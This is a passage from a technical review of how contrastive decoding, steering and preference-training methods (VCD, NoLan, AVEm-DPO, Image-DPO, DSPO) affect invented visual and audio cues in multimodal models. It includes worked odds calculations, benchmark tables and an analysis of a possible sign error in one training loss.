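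Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, had more success strengthening the influence of sound in the same model, on ordinary questions without false claims. They selected the 20 of its 1,024 attention heads whose attention to the recording was most closely related to whether the answer was correct. A score based on these heads was also higher when replacing the recording with silence changed the answer. They then calculated how the network's vectors in the layers containing these heads differed between the recording and silence, and added a multiple of that difference to the final layer.

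Adding the difference raised accuracy on MMAU, a benchmark of speech, music and other sounds, from 49.2% to 57.3% in Qwen2-Audio and from 64.5% to 69.4% in R1-AQA (2025), a related model. With randomly chosen heads, the gain was only about two points. The addition could not have helped if the network had lost the sound entirely, so some of the evidence was present but had too little influence. Text may have outweighed this evidence, or the evidence may have been weak. The benchmark has no conflicts between text and sound that would distinguish the two explanations.

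Of these internal studies, the emotion test by Banerjee and colleagues comes closest to addressing invented emotional cues. It shows how a written claim can replace the emotion in a voice, but not why a model that has heard a calm, sad voice would report sobbing. Nearly all of the models studied are also small, because this work requires access to a network's internals and most researchers chose open models with 10 billion parameters or fewer.

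## What happens when the prior is weakened

If text expectations cause a model to invent tears, weakening those expectations should make it report fewer invented tears but still report real ones. A test should measure both, because a model that writes less or answers "no" more often will also invent fewer tears.

Researchers weaken the prior in two main ways. Contrastive decoding changes how a finished model picks each word, and preference optimization retrains the model.

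### Counting the image twice

Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores of a comparison run, which has no image or a degraded one, from those of the normal run. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, give the general rule as

adjusted score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × comparison score

The difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of their odds. The number α sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1.

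In the example of the woman with dry cheeks, the text alone favours "tears" 9:1 and the picture favours "no tears" 4:1. The normal run therefore gives "tears" odds of 2.25:1, or 69%. With α = 1, the rule squares these odds and divides them by the text-only odds, which gives 2.25²/9 = 0.56:1, or 36%. If she really is crying and the picture favours "tears" 4:1, the rule raises the odds of "tears" from 36:1 to 144:1. So in the ideal case, the rule makes the invented cue less likely without losing the real one.

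The rule doesn't actually remove the prior. By Bayes' rule, the normal score is the sum of a text term and an image term, and the comparison score is ideally the text term alone. Substituting these gives

adjusted score = text term + (1 + α) × image term

The prior keeps its full weight, but the evidence from the image is counted twice, so odds of 4 to 1 against "tears" become 16 to 1. This helps a model that gave too little weight to a clear image. But if the image only justifies 4 to 1, the rule makes the model too confident that the cheeks are dry.

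### Noise or no picture

Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), published in 2024, uses the same picture with added noise for its comparison run. Ren and colleagues' method, NoLan, leaves the picture out of that run. One of their examples shows why this might help. The picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, but LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) wrote "seven" both with and without it.

NoLan has two versions. NoLan-Base sets α to 1, while NoLan-Plus calculates it at each step:

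α = 0.8 × [tanh(1/γ) + 1]

Here γ is the average of the two KL divergences between the normal and text-only probabilities. The less the picture changes the probabilities, the larger α becomes, up to a maximum of 1.6. With the average divergences that Ren and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B, α would be about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for correct ones, which is a modest adjustment.

Ren and colleagues compare these methods with ordinary sampling, which draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely answer. The next table combines their results on POPE's yes/no questions about objects, with the first three rows from Ren and colleagues and the last two from Yin and colleagues. Half the questions are about objects that are present,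 so we can calculate from the published scores how often the model accepted an absent object.

| Decoding method | MSCOCO, random absent objects: accuracy / absent objects accepted | GQA, absent objects that suit the scene: accuracy / absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3% / 6.2% | 75.1% / 29.0% |
| VCD with sampling | 87.7% / 7.8% | 76.1% / 36.6% |
| NoLan-Base with sampling | 86.7% / 2.6% | 80.7% / 21.6% |
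| Greedy, no contrast | 87.1% / 2.1% | 80.9% / 23.1% |
| VCD with greedy decoding | 88.6% / 7.8% | 78.0% / 35.3% |

NoLan passes the causal test when compared with sampling, because the model accepted fewer absent objects and recognised more real ones. But greedy decoding did almost exactly as well without any contrast. This comparison is rough because the two studies' set-ups may differ, but it suggests that most of NoLan's gain on these questions comes from removing randomness.

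In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA was asked whether a picture contains a cell phone and gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling therefore gives the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. If the text-only run gave both answers equal probability, NoLan-Base would square the odds of "no", raising them from 10:1 to 107:1. Errors would fall below 1%, even though there was no text expectation to remove.

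The baseline is also unstable. Ren and colleagues measured 64.9% for sampling across all the MSCOCO questions with a different question template, but 81.4% in their other comparison. A method can therefore gain many points just by repairing a poor baseline.

### VCD's extra yes answers

VCD fails the test in the table because it made the model accept more absent objects, under both sampling and greedy decoding. Accuracy on MSCOCO still rose because the model also accepted more objects that were present. The model became slightly worse at telling present from absent objects, as measured by d′ from signal detection theory. With greedy decoding, d′ fell from 2.75 to 2.46 on MSCOCO and from 1.77 to 1.74 on GQA.

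Yin and colleagues traced the extra "yes" answers to the comparison run, which uses a noisy picture. They expected noise to make the model hallucinate objects, but it mostly made the model answer "no". On MSCOCO, the model answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with the clear picture and 28.2% with the noisy one. Subtracting the noisy run's scores, which favour "no", pushes the final answer towards "yes". This raises accuracy where the model had said "no" too often and lowers it where the model had said "yes" too often. Instructing the model to answer "yes" if possible produced similar gains on POPE.

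VCD also has a plausibility constraint, which discards any word whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely word's. In the cell phone example, the constraint removes "yes" and leaves only "no". Yin and colleagues added this constraint alone to ordinary sampling and got nearly all the gain that researchers had credited to contrastive decoding.

They conclude that the gains are entirely unrelated to reducing hallucinations. The evidence supports this well for VCD on POPE, but they did not test NoLan, and yes/no questions can show little about effects on longer descriptions.

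Bendre and colleagues therefore extended the critique to captions and to the network's internal activity. They examined VCD and two related methods. Instruction Contrastive Decoding adds a misleading instruction to the comparison run, and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative image tokens in that run.

A method that corrects hallucinations should push "yes" down more when the object is absent than when it is present. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD's adjustment favored a true "yes" over a false one 52.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. SID's did so 69.1% of the time, but it made "yes" more likely even for absent objects, multiplying the odds by about 5 on average, compared with 22 for present ones. A probe could read whether the object was present from layer 8 of the network, so the information needed for a selective correction was available.

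In captions, greedy decoding accounted for most of the improvement that researchers had attributed to the three methods. The contrast raised the scores of absent objects as often as it lowered them. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random noise of about the same size, hallucination scores were at least as good.

VCD's gains are therefore poor evidence that the prior causes hallucinations. Its failure isn't evidence against that claim either, because a noisy picture can make a model answer more cautiously instead of showing what it would answer from text alone. Newer methods can be harder to interpret because they combine several fixes. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of up to 6.9 points on POPE, but its method redirects attention and alters stored image information in addition to contrasting against the prior.

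### Training against invented cues

Chaubey and colleagues retrained their own base model, an adaptation of Emotion-LLaMA, with a method called AVEm-DPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 41,687 training examples from two collections of emotional video clips, neither of which they used in their tests. The training has three parts:

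- **Rejected answers.** Each chosen answer has two rejected versions. In one clip, a woman says "I'm so tired," and the chosen answer cites her words as a sign of sadness. One rejected answer cites the melancholic piano music, and the other cites loud crying that isn't in the clip.
- **Swapped inputs.** The answer stays the same, but the sound or video comes from a clip with a different emotion, and the model learns to make the answer less likely. If the question is about body language, only the video changes.
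- **A text-prior term.** A text-only model scores both answers, and the training objective includes the difference between the scores.

Ninety people checked a sample of 1,000 examples. A majority of each example's reviewers agreed with the chosen answer in 912 cases and with the invented-cue version in 856, so about one in seven invented cues was doubtful.

### The sign of the text-prior term

The stated aim of the text-prior term is to penalise answers that text alone could explain. Chaubey and colleagues give the training loss for one rejected answer, averaged over all pairs, in their equation 8:

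loss = −log σ( β [log πθ(y⁺|a,v,x)/πref(y⁺|a,v,x) − log πθ(y⁻|a,v,x)/πref(y⁻|a,v,x)] − γ [log πtext(y⁺|x) − log πtext(y⁻|x)] )

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, a the sound, v the video and x the prompt. The model being trained is πθ, πref is a fixed copy from before this training, and πtext is the text-only model. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights are β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2.

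Call the first part, with β, the margin M, and the second part, with γ, the offset C. The loss is then −log σ(M − C). Training changes M but not C, because the text-only model is frozen. C is therefore a constant for each pair, and its only role is to change how strongly training pushes on that pair:

push = σ(C − M)

At the start, πθ and πref are identical, so M is zero. If the text-only model assigns the answer with invented crying 20 times the probability of the correct answer, then C is −0.2 × ln 20, or about −0.6.

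| Case | C | Push with the printed minus sign | Push with a plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text-prior term | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Invented-cue answer is 20 times likelier as text | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Correct answer is 20 times likelier as text | +0.6 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

As printed, the term weakens training where text favours the invented cue, the opposite of the stated aim. A plus sign would strengthen training there.

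The error may come from the derivation. DPO assumes that the model maximises a reward and that the same reward explains which answers people prefer. If the model should instead maximise that reward minus γ log πtext, solving for the original reward means adding γ log πtext, so the term also has a plus sign in the loss.

The minus sign could be a misprint, but the appendix repeats it in the version for two rejected answers. Chaubey and colleagues released a trained model, and its page links to their code, where readers can check which sign was used in training. If training did use the minus sign, the term could still have helped in another way. For example, if the text-only model usually favoured the chosen answer, the term would have strengthened training on most pairs.

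### From 39% to 98%

Whatever its sign, the term had a large effect on scores on EmoReAlM, the benchmark of questions about emotional cues. The table shows the base model's scores before and after training, and its scores when Chaubey and colleagues left parts out. The last column covers the benchmark's four-choice questions.

| Version of the model | Invented cues rejected | Irrelevant cues rejected | Four-choice questions correct |
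|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.2% | 47.3% | 77.3% |
| Contrastive decoding instead of training | 54.8% | 50.9% | 79.1% |
| Full training | 97.6% | 92.7% | 85.2% |
| Training without the text-prior term | 77.8% | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| Training without swapped inputs | 88.1% | 86.2% | 81.0% |

Removing the text-prior term lowered the score by 19.8 points on invented cues but only 5.6 on irrelevant ones. This difference is expected if the term weakens text expectations, because invented cues fit the emotion and irrelevant ones don't. It is the best evidence in the study that the prior contributes to the errors, although it is unclear from the printed formula how the term could have this effect.

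The contrastive decoding in this comparison used noisy sound and video, as VCD does. Unlike on POPE, it made the model reject more false details. Perhaps the model still answered "yes" to a plausible cue when the clip was noisy, so subtracting the scores from the noisy clip pushed it towards "no".

After training, the model also accepted more real cues, so the gain did not come only from answering "no" more often. The share of real cues it accepted rose from 65.4% to 70.7% for sounds and from 87.2% to 93.1% for visual cues. The study labels these figures "precision", but its reported totals confirm that they measure accuracy on questions whose answer is yes. For sounds after training, the model accepted 70.7% of real cues and rejected 94.6% of false ones, and the average of the two, 82.65%, matches the reported overall accuracy of 82.6%.

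The model's d′ also rose, from 0.2 to 2.2 for sounds and from 1.0 to 3.2 for visual cues. Chaubey and colleagues got similar results when they trained a version of Emotion-LLaMA, which also accepted more real cues and rejected about 90% of the false ones.

The published ablation doesn't report what share of real cues the model accepts when trained without the text-prior term, but the other scores imply roughly 76%, compared with 82% after full training. So the term apparently didn't reduce invented cues by making the model reject everything.

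### Training answers that resemble the test

The benchmark and the training data came from similar pipelines. One rejected training answer mentions fists clenched in frustration, and one test question asks whether a man's clenched fist is a sign of anger. A model could learn that such cues are often false in this kind of data without analyzing the clip more carefully.

Two comparisons suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Ordinary DPO on the same training data, with one of the two rejected answers chosen at random, raised the rejection rate for invented cues to only about 48%. When Chaubey and colleagues kept the rest of their method but replaced the rejected answers with ones irrelevant to both the clip and the emotion, the model still rejected 88.9% of invented cues. Most of the gain therefore didn't require training examples of plausible invented cues.

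The chosen answers, the question style and the short clips still resembled the test. Free descriptions are a harder check because no question names the cue. On EMER, the score GPT-4o gave for avoiding invented cues rose from 5.19 to 6.75 out of 10. This supports some transfer, but the improvement is much smaller than the jump from 39% to 98% might suggest, and GPT-4o graded the descriptions without seeing the clips.

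### The same answer with a different input

Luo and colleagues, who built the ViLP conflict test, use another method to reduce reliance on text, which they call Image-DPO. Each preference pair keeps the question and answer the same and changes only the picture. The preferred example has the original picture, and the rejected example has a version they edited, blurred or pixelated.

The text prior cannot help a model tell these examples apart because their text is identical, so the model has to make its answer depend on the picture to reduce the loss. Luo and colleagues compared Image-DPO with Text-DPO, which keeps the picture fixed and varies the answer, and Image-DPO scored higher on every measure. This is good evidence that training with contrasting pictures helps, but the method strengthens the picture's influence in general, so a better score doesn't show how much of the original error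 came from text.

Blurring may also have a drawback. If the picture shows a giraffe and the question asks for the tall animal with the longest neck, "giraffe" is still the best guess when the picture is blurred, so training that makes this answer less likely could weaken a useful expectation.

*Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) applies both kinds of contrast to sound. Its method, Audio-Contrastive Preference Optimization, replaces a video's soundtrack with another clip's. The model learns to prefer a description of the new sound over a description of the picture when asked what it hears. It also learns to give the original audiovisual caption a lower probability when the soundtrack no longer supports it.

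Training on 5,000 clips changed only the part of VideoLLaMA 2 (2024) that connects the audio encoder to the language model. On AVHBench's questions about sounds that the picture suggests, the model then reported hearing absent sounds about 23% of the time, down from about 40%. It also reported fewer of the sounds that were present, 82.8% instead of 88.5%. Its d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.7, so it became better at telling present sounds from absent ones as well as more cautious.

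For descriptions of swapped soundtracks, the CIDEr score, which measures similarity to a reference description, rose from 13.1 to 30.6 (multiplied by 100). In one example, a video of frogs had a soundtrack containing a woman's voice and a cat's meow. Only the model with the new training described those sounds, while the other versions of the model reported croaking.

However, the expectation in this study comes mainly from the picture. A police car suggests a siren, and the training weakens that link. The study shows that expectations can cause a model to invent sounds, but not that expectations learned from text do so. Researchers could adapt the method to text by keeping a sad transcript and replacing a sobbing voice with a calm one.

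### A reward for evidence that matters

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DSPO*, rewarded a model for pointing to evidence that affected its conclusion. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025), draws a box around the part of a picture that signals an emotion and lists five candidate emotions. The software then masks the box and measures how far the candidates' probabilities fall:

reward = average fall in probability × (1 − share of the picture inside the box)

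If masking a box that covers 10% of the picture lowers the average probability from 0.5 to 0.3, the reward is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The second factor discourages the model from drawing a box around everything.

Adding masking to ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed emotion accuracy. The average over three datasets rose from 60.9% to 61.3%, and accuracy fell slightly on one of them. Masking helped more when combined with a second reward for plausible alternative emotions, raising the average from 64.2% to 65.8%. Masking random boxes lowered the average to 57.2%, so the location of the mask mattered.

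Ye and colleagues measured only whether the model got the emotion right, not whether it invented fewer cues. The reward also checks only the box, not its description. A model could draw a box around a dry, frowning face and write that it is covered in tears. Masking the face would still make "sad" less likely, so the model would receive the reward despite inventing the tears. Catching this would require editing only the claimed tears or checking the description separately.

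### Lost answers

Most of these methods made some answers worse. On a test that covers counting, NoLan-Base lowered InstructBLIP's (2023) score from 75.3 to 61.7, although it raised LLaVA-1.5's from 124.7 to 145.0. The prior may have helped InstructBLIP guess sensible numbers when it perceived the objects poorly, but Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation.

AVEm-DPO raised the base model's average accuracy over seven emotions from 56.8% to 58.5%, but accuracy on disgust fell from 27.6% to 17.2%. Chaubey and colleagues attribute the poor result for disgust to having too few training examples. Even after training, the model rejected 29% of the real sounds in EmoReAlM's yes/no questions.

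The audio training made some descriptions of pictures less specific. In one case, the description of a package with a sandwich became "crumpling plastic". Baid and colleagues also found that the model relied too much on audio when it was trained only on the pairs with a fixed caption and changing sound. FADE, which damps feed-forward blocks directly, made LLaVA mention fewer real objects as well as fewer invented ones.

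These losses don't prove that a useful prior was removed, since retraining and altered decoding can harm a model in other ways. LanP's partly hidden objects would be a better test. If a method helps a model reject invented tears but leaves it unable to infer a half-hidden object, the method has probably weakened the prior too much.
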